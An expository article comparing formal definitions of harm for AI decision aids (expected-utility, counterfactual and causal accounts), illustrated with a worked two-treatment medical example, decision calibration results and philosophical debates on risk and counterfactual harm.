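# Formal definitions of harm in AI decision support: expected utility, realised outcomes and reference distributions

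## What a definition of harm has to compare

A decision aid is an AI system that recommends an action to a person or takes the action on that person's behalf. Examples include systems that propose drug doses, manage investments or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A formal definition of harm is a rule that uses a mathematical description of a case to determine whether the system's advice made the user worse off, and often by how much. Here, "user" means the person whose welfare is at stake, even when a doctor or judge makes the decision.

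Several such rules exist, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same advice even when nobody disputes the facts. The choice between them matters to lawmakers. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) found over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission had itself noted calls for a definition. Philosophers had long been looking for one. Bradley, whom the paper quotes, had abandoned the notion as "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

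### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A medical example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows how the rules can conflict. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, whose disease progresses as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A decision aid has to recommend one of them.

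The two treatments have the same recovery rate. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients. Treatment 1 cures 60%, and half of the remaining 40% recover without help, which brings the total to 80%. A randomised trial would therefore show about 80% survival under either treatment and 50% without any, and an aid that ranked treatments by survival would rank the two equally.

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey for this, but *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a follow-up by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, accepts the observation even though it rejects much of the analysis built on the example. Richens and colleagues explain the preference by pointing out that everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas some of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived without treatment.

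Y0 is what would happen to a given patient without treatment, Y1 what would happen under treatment 1, and Y2 what would happen under treatment 2. Each of these potential outcomes is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if she dies. Every patient has all three, but nobody can observe more than one. Once she has taken treatment 2, for example, her Y0 and Y1 can't be observed.

Patients fall into four types, depending on their outcomes with and without treatment. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) also uses this classification. The shares of each type for the two treatments are as follows.

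| Type of patient | Untreated | Treated | Share, treatment 1 | Share, treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Saved by the treatment | dies | recovers | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Killed by the treatment | recovers | dies | 0 | 0.1 |

Each column is a joint distribution, giving the share of people with each combination of the two potential outcomes. Adding rows gives the separate distribution of each outcome. Recovery with treatment is the first row plus the second, which is 0.8 in both columns. Recovery without treatment is the first row plus the last, which is 0.5 in both. The columns have the same totals but differ in every cell, so even exact totals cannot show which column belongs to which treatment.

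Where do the cells come from, then? The percentages in the story leave something open, because "kills 20%" is silent on which 20%. Richens and colleagues fill the gap with a structural causal model. Such a model consists of equations, one for each variable, together with random inputs from outside. Once the inputs have their values, the equations determine everything else, including what would have happened under actions that nobody took. Here the inputs are three hidden traits of the patient, independent of one another. Half of all patients are robust and would survive the disease unaided; 40% are resistant to treatment 1; 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The equations are short:

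- Y0 = 1 if the patient is robust, otherwise 0.
- Y1 = 1 if the patient is robust or is not resistant, otherwise 0.
- Y2 = 1 if the patient is not allergic, otherwise 0.

The figures in the table come from multiplying the proportions of patients with each trait. Treatment 1 saves the patients who are neither robust nor resistant, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the total. It kills nobody, because robust patients recover under it whatever their other traits. Treatment 2 kills the patients who are robust and allergic, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the total.

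This result depends heavily on the assumption that the allergy is independent of robustness. If the allergy occurred only in people who are not robust, one patient in five would still be allergic and treatment 2 would still show 80% recovery. But everyone it killed would have died of the disease anyway, and its column in the table would be identical to that of treatment 1. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that even an ideal randomised trial does not generally establish how the potential outcomes combine within a person. The figure of 10% of patients killed by treatment 2 therefore comes from the model, and relying on it requires accepting the model.

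### What goes into a definition

Every definition of harm in this literature needs a utility function, a probability distribution over the outcomes of the advice, and a reference to compare that distribution with.

A utility function assigns a number to how good a result is for the user. In the example, recovery has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. In the general setup of Richens and colleagues, utility can also depend on the action and the circumstances, so it can reflect, for example, that a patient minds having an operation even if it works. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for either treatment and 0.5 for no treatment. These probabilities are the true frequencies in the model. The aid's forecast and the patient's beliefs may differ from them, in which case they would give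 a different average.

Whether one treatment has a higher expected utility than another can depend entirely on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one in six dies within a year and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics prevent all of these deaths and cure half of the patients, with side effects, but leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form of the disease. If the utility of each outcome is its rank among the six in the example, from death (1) to full cure without side effects (6), both options have an expected utility of 3.5. If only survival counts, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected utility is 1 with antibiotics and 5/6 without treatment.

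The result of advice can mean either the range of possible outcomes before anyone acts or the realised outcome, which is what actually happened. The two require different calculations even under the same definition of harm. Before a patient takes treatment 2, the chance that she will die from it but would have lived untreated is one in ten. If she takes it and dies, she must have been allergic. Because allergy and robustness are independent in the model, the chance that she would have lived untreated is now one in two, although neither the definition nor the facts about the drug have changed. For treatment 1, the chance of such a death is zero both before and after.

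When an aid only makes recommendations, the distribution also has to cover how people act on them. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents an economic model in which a person receives a signal from an AI and can acquire further information herself. The advice counts as harmful if her expected payoff is lower than it would be in the same problem without the AI. In this model, such harm is impossible when the world can be in only two states, but it can occur when there are three.

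That benchmark is one of many possible references. For the two treatments, the natural candidate is no treatment, while Sawant and Stensrud use the existing standard of care. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts how AI safety researchers have compared an artificial agent with one that takes no action, a system that does no optimising, and an agent that always hands the decision to a human. A reference can also be a distribution of actions or outcomes, or a level of utility.

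People who agree on everything else may still disagree about the reference. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than human doctors but occasionally misses an operable tumour. A patient with such a tumour goes without surgery and dies. Both sides accept that a human reader would probably have caught it, but they disagree about what to compare his death with, and more data about the scan would not settle that. The family compares it with the outcome he would have had with a human reader. The hospital replies that using the system is the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

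### Three families of definition

On the expected-utility view, advice is harmful if it gives the user lower expected utility than the reference would. Sarvet and Stensrud call this interventionist harm, because an experimenter who intervenes on the treatment can measure both averages. With no treatment as the reference, neither drug is harmful. Each raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so the two are equally good on this view.

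On the counterfactual view, advice harms a user if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the reference. By this definition, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, as shown in the last row of the table. An action can harm some people in this sense even if it performs better on average than its alternative. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to systems that learn by trial and error, defines the harm rate of such an action as the proportion of individuals for whom it does worse than the alternative.

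On the causal view, advice harms a user if it causes an outcome with a utility below a default level that counts as good enough. Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 1 is now harmful because they compare it with every available option, including treatment 2. Patients who are not robust, are resistant and are not allergic die under treatment 1 but would have recovered under treatment 2. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients.

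The 20% figure needs further explanation. Some of the patients who die after treatment 2, 4% of the total, are not robust, are resistant and are allergic. Under treatment 1 the disease kills them, so Beckers and colleagues do not count the treatment as a cause. Under treatment 2 the drug kills them before the disease can, so the treatment does count as a cause, much as a gunman causes the death of a man who had already swallowed a fatal poison. All three potential outcomes for these patients are death, yet whether the treatment counts as a cause depends on which drug they took.

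The families of definitions differ in how much information they require. Expected-utility harm requires only the separate distributions, which are the totals of the table. Counterfactual harm requires the cells, which means knowing or assuming how one person's potential outcomes are related. Causal harm may also require the model's equations, because two deaths with identical potential outcomes can come about in different ways, and the equations are needed to distinguish them. Definitions that capture more of what people ordinarily mean by harm also depend on more that nobody can observe directly.

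The table also illustrates a moral disagreement. In a hundred patients, treatment 2 saves 40 and treatment 1 saves 30, but treatment 2 also kills ten, in this sense, whom treatment 1 would not have killed. Both treatments therefore save a net 30 patients compared with no treatment. Someone who judges them by expected utility thinks the ten extra rescues fully offset the ten extra deaths. Richens and colleagues think an agent may reasonably reject that trade-off and give harm more weight than an equal benefit, an attitude they call harm aversion.

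Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that the extra weight has a good basis. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it. Ranking one above the other treats giving the drug as something the doctor does and withholding it as something she merely allows. Many people accept that distinction, and the medical maxim "first, do no harm" seems to support it. But the doctor or decision aid has to choose before anyone knows which row of the table the patient belongs to. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of killing the patient and a 40% chance of saving them, compared with zero and 30% for treatment 1, and the patient's overall chance of survival is 80% with either.

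## Harm as a fall in expected utility, and what the user was led to expect

A doctor who does not know which row of the table her patient belongs to can still compare averages, and the expected-utility definition of harm uses nothing else. Sarvet and Stensrud state it for a patient with known features L = l, such as her age and test results, who could receive a treatment (a = 1) or go without (a = 0). If μ(Ya, a) is the utility of her outcome under option a, the treatment is harmful when

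E[μ(Y1, 1) | L = l] < E[μ(Y0, 0) | L = l].

In words, patients like her do worse on average with the treatment than without it, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two averages. The reference here is no treatment, but it could be any other, such as a rival drug.

Expected utility gives each action a single number, so any set of actions can be completely ranked. Sawant and Stensrud add a third option to their tuberculosis example, a weak antibiotic that fully cures one patient in six and leaves the others with a drug-resistant infection. Its expected utility on their scale is also 3.5, so all three options tie. Comparing them by how many patients each would leave better or worse off can instead produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

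In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so treated and untreated patients do not differ systematically. The average outcome among treated patients with features l therefore estimates the average outcome if all such patients were treated. Using that estimate for later decisions requires assuming that patients outside the trial resemble those in it and that outcome frequencies have not changed since the trial, neither of which randomisation can guarantee.

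### Equal averages

The main objection is that the definition cannot distinguish between the two treatments, because an extra rescue offsets each extra death under treatment 2.

Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they promote neither approach, set out several replies, including one from medical ethics. In a standard textbook, Beauchamp and Childress treat the duty to do no harm as including a duty not to impose risks of harm, and they judge breaches against a standard of due care. Doctors routinely meet that standard when they use a new treatment that trials have found no worse than the old one, even if some patients would have done better on the old one. If meeting the standard is enough to "do no harm", harm in the maxim cannot mean counterfactual harm. This argument shows what the profession permits, but a critic can answer that permitted harm is still harm, and that due care is a reason to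 excuse the doctor for causing it.

A second reply is that avoiding counterfactual harm leads to more deaths. Suppose only 18% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, so it cures 82%. It still kills some patients who would have lived without it, 9% of the total (0.5 × 0.18). If a decision aid is barred from recommending any treatment that kills more than 5% of patients in this way, it has to recommend treatment 1, and two more patients in every hundred die. The statisticians Dawid and Senn have called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Its supporters can say that not all deaths weigh the same, but nobody ever learns which type a patient was, so nobody can check directly whether a policy designed around those types achieved its aim.

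American malpractice law seems to support the critics, because liability depends on whether the patient would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if courts require certainty, they need only the separate distributions of outcomes with and without treatment. A court can be certain that the treatment killed a patient who would otherwise have lived only if patients like her always die with it and always survive without it, and an experiment can measure both averages. This reply depends on courts demanding certainty, because the joint distribution would matter again under a standard of "more likely than not".

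The objection is also weaker where doctors can test patients. Take treatment 2 in its original form, and suppose there is a test for the allergy. For a patient who tests positive, expected utility is 0 with treatment 2 and 0.5 without treatment, so the harm is 0.5. No test could show a similar harm from treatment 1, because in the model it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. Doctors could then give treatment 2 to everyone without the allergy and treatment 1 to the rest, for a recovery rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. So the expected-utility definition can distinguish between the treatments, but only with information that can change what the doctor does.

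Whether a treatment counts as harmful therefore depends on the state of medical knowledge. Sarvet and Stensrud count a patient's feature only if someone has measured it before treatment and the investigator knows which option does better on average for patients who have it. The same prescription for the same allergic patient counts as harmful only after a test for the allergy becomes available.

### Whose expectation counts

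The patient's beliefs, the aid's forecast and the true frequencies can give different averages, so the definition must specify which one it uses. If it used the patient's beliefs, an aid could make bad advice count as harmless by persuading her that the advice was good. If it used the aid's forecast, an aid would never count as harmful as long as it always recommended the action with the highest forecast utility, however poor the forecast was. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore use the true distribution in the setting where someone makes the decision, which may differ from the one in the trial.

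The forecast does affect a different quantity, the gap between the utility the user was led to expect and the utility she gets. In the notation of *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025), U(p; q) is the expected utility of a person who takes the best action for a forecast probability p when the true probability is q. The user is led to expect U(p; p) and on average receives U(p; q), so the shortfall is U(p; p) − U(p; q). Unlike harm, this shortfall does not involve an alternative action.

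Suppose again that utility depends only on recovery. An aid forecasts a 0.9 chance of recovery with surgery and a 0.8 chance with a drug. The drug forecast is correct, and the patient chooses surgery.

| True chance of recovery with surgery | Shortfall against the promise of 0.9 | Harm against the drug at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | none (a gain of 0.05) |
| 0.95 | none | none (a gain of 0.15) |

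In the first row, the patient's chance with surgery was 0.2 lower than the aid predicted and 0.1 lower than it would have been with the drug. In the second row, the aid also overestimated the chance with surgery, but its advice was right. If the aid is correct about the drug, the harm equals the shortfall from the prediction minus surgery's predicted advantage over the drug, which was 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Overestimating the chance with surgery therefore does no harm unless the error exceeds 0.1.

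The operation's small advantage over the drug is easily lost. If the operation's pain and time reduce the patient's utility by 0.07, the aid's forecast implies an expected utility of 0.83, still above the drug's. But with a true recovery rate of 0.85, her expected utility is 0.78, so the second row now contains a harm of 0.02.

Harm can also occur without any shortfall, when the aid is wrong about the option the patient does not take. Suppose it correctly estimates the expected utility of surgery at 0.75, but puts the drug at 0.7 when the true value is 0.8. The patient chooses surgery, and her expected utility matches the aid's estimate but is 0.05 lower than it would have been with the drug. Following up patients after surgery would not reveal the mistake.

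### When forecasts keep their promises on average

A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for anyone who treats such a forecast as the true probability and picks the best action. The first, "no surprises", is that her average loss equals the loss she expected. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better on average.

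Neither guarantee requires the forecast to be informative. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) illustrate this with two calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative. Similarly, an aid that tells every patient she has an 80% chance with Treatment 2 is perfectly calibrated, even though a fifth of those patients are allergic and have no chance.

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for a long list of diseases can produce an enormous number of different forecasts, and checking it would take enough patients behind each one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition, decision calibration, on the grounds that only errors that could change a decision matter. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the patient's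 true condition is y, and let δ be a rule that picks an action from the forecast. The forecast is decision calibrated for a given set of losses and rules if every matching pair satisfies

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(forecast))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(forecast))].

Here Y is the patient's actual condition and Ŷ is a condition drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. The hospital can calculate the left side before it treats anyone, and the right side is the loss it will actually incur.

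Zhao and colleagues prove that if the equation holds for a set of losses and the rules optimal under them, a user whose loss is in the set has both guarantees. Choosing the action with the lowest forecast loss produces the forecast loss on average, and no rule optimal for another loss in the set does better. For users who choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed to check or repair a forecast grows polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, whereas the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

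An algorithm repairs the forecasts in rounds. In each round, it looks for the division of the forecasts into groups, one per action, that has the largest average errors, then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error. It stops when no division has an average error above a chosen tolerance.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on skin lesion images, using a neural network that gave probabilities for seven conditions and was about 90% accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but after recalibration the two nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, recalibration considerably reduced the gap between predicted and true loss but only slightly reduced the loss itself. The hospital therefore benefited mainly from being able to predict the losses from its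 decisions more accurately.

The guarantees hold only if the user's loss function belongs to the advertised set and she bases her choice on the forecast alone, so they do not cover a doctor who also relies on what she notices at the bedside. The patients must also come from the same population as those used for calibration, and the forecast must not itself change the outcomes. Even then, the guarantees concern averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a medical provider cannot use them to assure each patient that her own expected loss is low.

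Decision calibration also limits expected-utility harm. This follows from the definition, although Zhao and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. With surgery and a drug as the two actions, their result covers the rule "give everyone the drug", because that rule is the best one under some loss function. Following the forecast must therefore do at least as well on average as giving everyone the drug. The two policies differ only for patients whom the aid sends to surgery, so those patients as a group do no worse than they would with the drug. This requires the aid to forecast outcomes correctly, in the required sense, under both options, including the one each patient does not take. Some subgroup may still do worse, and if the reference is a doctor who uses information that the forecast omits, the whole group may do worse.

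### Stronger guarantees and the problem of checking them

Earlier results on decision calibration showed that a user cannot improve on the forecast by replacing one recommended action with another throughout, such as giving the drug whenever the forecast favours surgery. They did not rule out improvement from a more elaborate rule, such as one that treats a forecast of 0.81 differently from one of 0.95 even though both favour surgery. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best rule for a cautious user is to trust the forecast if it is decision calibrated. Such a user considers every pattern of true outcomes compatible with the calibration guarantee and picks the rule with the best worst case.

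With weaker calibration, the cautious rule can differ from trusting the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues compared the two on data about bicycle hire, where the user had to choose how much capacity to provide. Under ordinary conditions, trusting the forecast gave an average utility of 0.474 and the cautious rule gave 0.463. When they changed the outcomes to hurt the trusting user as much as the calibration guarantee allowed, trusting the forecast gave 0.393 and the cautious rule gave 0.412. Both differences were small, and data on house prices showed the same pattern.

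These results assume a finite number of actions and a utility that is linear in whatever the aid forecasts. Linearity always holds if the aid gives a probability for every possible outcome. It can fail if the aid forecasts only an average, such as a patient's mean blood pressure, when the danger comes from very high or low readings. The aid can forecast additional quantities until the utility is linear in them, but the number needed can grow exponentially. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies how to achieve decision calibration without that growth.

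Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a hospital would want to know how much it could lose by trusting one. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduced a measure of this called calibration decision loss, which is the largest average payoff that any user, with payoffs on a fixed scale, could lose by trusting the forecasts as they stand instead of correcting them. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that the measure follows directly from the guarantee that calibrated forecasts give every user who maximises her expected payoff.

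Nobody can estimate this loss reliably from a finite sample, however. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If an aid gives each of a thousand patients a slightly different forecast, each forecast has only one outcome behind it. In hindsight, replacing every forecast with its outcome looks like a perfect correction, which makes the original forecasts look poor. In their example, the measured loss of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is at least 1/9, however large the sample. They conclude that if a measure limits the regret of every user who takes forecasts exactly at face value, it cannot also shrink to zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

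Gopalan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, such as lowering all the high ones. A limited sample is then enough to estimate the loss. The result also gives a theoretical basis for some standard recalibration methods. But the restriction leaves undetected any errors that order-preserving corrections can't fix.

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the corrections but have the user, roughly speaking, round the forecast to a suitable precision before choosing the best action. Their new measure limits her regret against every way of swapping her actions, and its error on a sample is close to the smallest possible. This seems the more useful of the two solutions for a hospital, which can tell its doctors to round but cannot know in advance what shape an aid's errors will take. The limit on regret does not cover a doctor who lets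 a difference in the third decimal place decide between two treatments.

### Sound advice and bad luck

These guarantees all concern averages, so we can infer little from them about any one case. Suppose surgery has a recovery rate of 0.95 and the drug has a rate of 0.8. The aid recommends surgery, and the patient dies. The advice was still right, even though one surgical patient in twenty does not recover. Now suppose surgery has a recovery rate of only 0.7 and the aid recommends it anyway. The advice is bad, but seven patients in ten recover after following it, and few of them will complain.

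A single result is also weak evidence about whether the forecast was correct. If the promised chance of recovery was 0.9, a death is three times as likely when the true chance is 0.7 as when it is 0.9, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. Fifty patients would usually be enough to tell these two rates apart, since about 45 should recover at 0.9 and about 35 at 0.7. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.9 would take several hundred patients.

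On the expected-utility definition, the patient who died after surgery at a rate of 0.7 and the one who recovered received equally harmful advice. Many people would say that only the patient who died was harmed. One reply is that exposure to the extra risk was already a harm, whatever happened next.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Philosophers and legal theorists have argued about this mainly through cases of danger on the road and attempted violence. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but whether she also harms him depends on whether imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm. Rowe calls the claim that it can the Risk Harm Thesis, and names Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani as defenders.

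The case against the thesis starts from the usual definition of risk as a likelihood that harm will occur. The harm has not occurred yet and may never occur. Adam gets home just as he would have if Beth had taken a taxi. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry holds that imposing a risk may be a wrong but cannot be a harm. Heidi Hurd objects that counting risk as harm is circular, because a risk has to be a risk of something, and if that something is harm, then harm cannot be defined to include the risk.

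Fear cannot be the answer, because Adam felt none. A 2013 review of Oberdiek's work, published on the legal site Jotwell, concludes more generally from such cases that if imposing a risk is wrong, it is wrong whether or not an injury follows, so the victim's distress cannot be what makes it wrong.

Oberdiek's own explanation is that risk reduces a person's autonomy by removing safe options. If a bullet passes just beside someone's head, one step to the left would have killed him, so he was less free to move than he thought. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, finds this an odd account of an attempted murder. She imagines the same shot fired at a person in a coma, who was not going to move. The shot leaves that person's options unchanged but still seems to matter morally.

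Placani defends the thesis only for risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and with the aim of causing harm. She uses Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to a person's interests and argues that everyone has an interest in dignity, which includes not being made a target. Shooting at someone sets back that interest at once, even if the bullet misses and the victim never learns of it. She can also answer Hurd's objection that the definition refers to itself, because the harm of being put at risk is different from the injury threatened.

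Placani's answer to Hurd is convincing, but it makes the probability less important than the thesis suggests. She says that the victim's dignity suffers even if we somehow know the bullet will miss. The harm then seems to come from the attacker's aim and to depend little on the size of the risk. Her argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a fall in someone's chances is a harm in itself.

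Defenders of that idea can argue that a chance of survival is itself valuable. People give up money and time to improve it, so someone whose chance falls has lost something she had reason to want. The expected-utility definition measures exactly this loss. If a hundred patients have surgery with a 0.7 chance of recovery when they could have had a drug with a 0.8 chance, each loses 0.1 in probability of recovery, and about ten more of them die than would have died with the drug. The lost chances add up to those same ten lives, so anyone who calls the lost chances a harm has to avoid counting the deaths as a further harm.

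Placani's argument does not apply to most medical advice, since the patient agrees to the treatment and nobody is trying to hurt her. But Placani also says that consent removes a wrong only if it is free and informed, so it matters whether the aid's promise is accurate. A patient who accepts surgery because the aid promised a 90% chance of recovery has agreed to a 10% risk of not recovering. If the true chance is 85%, she runs a 15% risk that nobody told her about, although surgery is still better for her than the drug.

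## Harm as ending up worse off than one would have been

The expected-utility definition gives the same answer for everyone who had surgery with a 70% chance of recovery when a drug offered 80%. The family of a patient who died after that surgery would probably want to know whether she would have lived if she had taken the drug. On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, the answer determines whether the surgery harmed her. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2022) describe this account as the view that an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. They count it among the two most prominent accounts of harm, alongside the view that an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state.

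### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

A simpler idea is that harming people means leaving them worse off than they were before. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, had to choose between the two ideas to define "harm" in John Stuart Mill's principle that the criminal law may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He requires, among other things, that a harmful act be wrongful and adversely affect the victim's interests. He adds a counterfactual condition, that those interests are in a worse state than if the agent had not acted as he did. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, prefers the before-and-after test to this condition.

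The tests give different answers when someone misses out on a gain. In one of Feinberg's cases, kidnappers hold a model captive so that she misses the Miss America contest, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no worse off than before the kidnapping, but much worse off than she would have been without it.

They also differ when someone's condition is already deteriorating, as it is for many patients in the treatment example. A patient who dies after treatment 1 is worse off than before she took it, though she would have died without it too. With either treatment, 20 patients in a hundred would count as worse off than before.

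A harder case for the counterfactual test involves a taxi driver whose careless driving breaks a passenger's leg on the way to the airport. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. He would have died if the driver had been careful, so under the test the driver seems not to have harmed him. Feinberg replies that the passenger was worse off until the crash, and that the driver must answer for the lasting injury because only a fluke made that period so short. Perry sees no good reason to limit the comparison to that period. If it covers everything that would have happened, the passenger was better off with a broken leg even before the plane went down. Perry concludes that harm is a worsening of someone's condition over time, although he thinks courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong.

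One way to resolve this is to separate overall harm from harm in a single respect. On this view, the driver harmed the passenger's leg but benefited him overall. A formal definition can express either kind of harm, depending on the utility function. The accident counts as a benefit if the function covers the passenger's whole life, but as a harm if it covers only the state of his leg.

### Objections to the account

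In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) answers five objections to the account. One, which the taxi case illustrates, is that the account makes it hard to see how we could harm people while benefiting them. Another is that it implies many harms where there is only one. A third comes from Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, in which the act that seems to harm a child is also the reason the child exists, so the child could not have been better off without it. Critics also say that the account blurs the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them, and that it gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where another harmful event would have happened instead. Klocksiem replies that "would have been better off" depends on context, as statements about what would have happened generally do, and argues that with two further distinctions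 the account can meet all five objections.

The objection about failing to benefit is still in dispute. If Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Bob would have been happier with them, the account seems to imply that she harmed him. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for a later proposal by Klocksiem, which distinguishes between there being harm and someone having done harm. Richens and colleagues instead define harm relative to a reference action, which must be specified first. If the reference is that Alice keeps her clubs, then keeping them harms nobody. This definition avoids the puzzle, but someone still has to decide when that reference is the right one.

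Matthew Hanser rejects the comparison of states altogether. He holds that people suffer harm when they lose a basic good or are prevented from receiving one, and that harming them means causing such an event. He also objects that it is not always clear which comparison a comparative account requires. Richens and colleagues reply that this ambiguity comes from ordinary statements about harm. The question "Was the treatment effective?" is ambiguous in the same way, because the answer depends on whether the alternative is no treatment or another drug.

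They also object that Hanser's definition of a loss cannot distinguish a death caused by the doctor from one caused by the disease. The objection is only partly fair, since Hanser can leave that distinction to a separate theory of causation. But a decision aid meant to avoid harming patients must make this distinction before it can recommend anything, and formal theories of causation also rely on comparisons with what would have happened otherwise.

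### The formula, term by term

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a quantity. Let a be the action, y the outcome, and x the context, meaning the features of the case that the action cannot affect. Let ā be the reference action and Yā the outcome that the same person would have had under it. If U is her utility function, the harm done by a, given that y happened, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

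The sum is over every outcome y* that she might have had under the reference. If the outcome is continuous, such as an amount of money, an integral replaces the sum.

The first factor is the probability that she would have had the outcome y* under the reference, given what happened to her. What happened is evidence about her hidden traits. With a structural causal model, one starts from the share of people with each combination of traits, discards the combinations that could not have produced the observed outcome, and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1. One then changes the action in the equations to the reference, keeps the traits fixed, and works out the outcome for each combination.

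This gives a 0.5 probability that a patient who died after taking treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, and a zero probability for a patient who died after taking treatment 1.

The second factor measures how much better off she would have been. Taking the maximum with zero means that only possibilities in which she would have been better off add to the harm. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient with a chronic illness (utility 0.5), and that without the treatment she would have been equally likely to recover (1) or die (0). Her average utility without treatment is also 0.5, so a plain average of the differences would be zero. With the maximum, only the possible recovery counts, as a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.5, so the harm is 0.25.

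Benefit, b(a, x, y), is defined the same way with the two utilities swapped, and here it is also 0.25. The treatment either harmed this patient by 0.5 or benefited her by 0.5, and nobody can tell which. The formula therefore gives an average over what might have happened to her otherwise, even though it is applied after the outcome is known.

The outcome y is also uncertain before anyone acts. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation for the two treatments, with no treatment as the reference, is as follows.

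| Treatment and outcome | Probability of the outcome | Chance of recovery if untreated | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, recovers | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Treatment 1, dies | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2, recovers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 2, dies | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because recovery is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is also the share of patients a treatment kills, and expected benefit is the share it saves.

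### Benefit minus harm

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues connects these quantities to expected utility:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

In words, the gain in expected utility from choosing an action over the reference equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

To prove this, take one person whose utility is u under the action and v under the reference. Her benefit is max{0, u − v} and her harm is max{0, v − u}. At least one of these is zero, so her benefit minus her harm always equals u − v. Averaged over everyone, expected benefit minus expected harm therefore equals the average of u − v. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so this equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the reference.

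The last step assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors could sense which patients were robust and treated only the others, the treated patients would have done worse without treatment than patients in general, so the averages would no longer match.

The gain is 0.3 for both treatments, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

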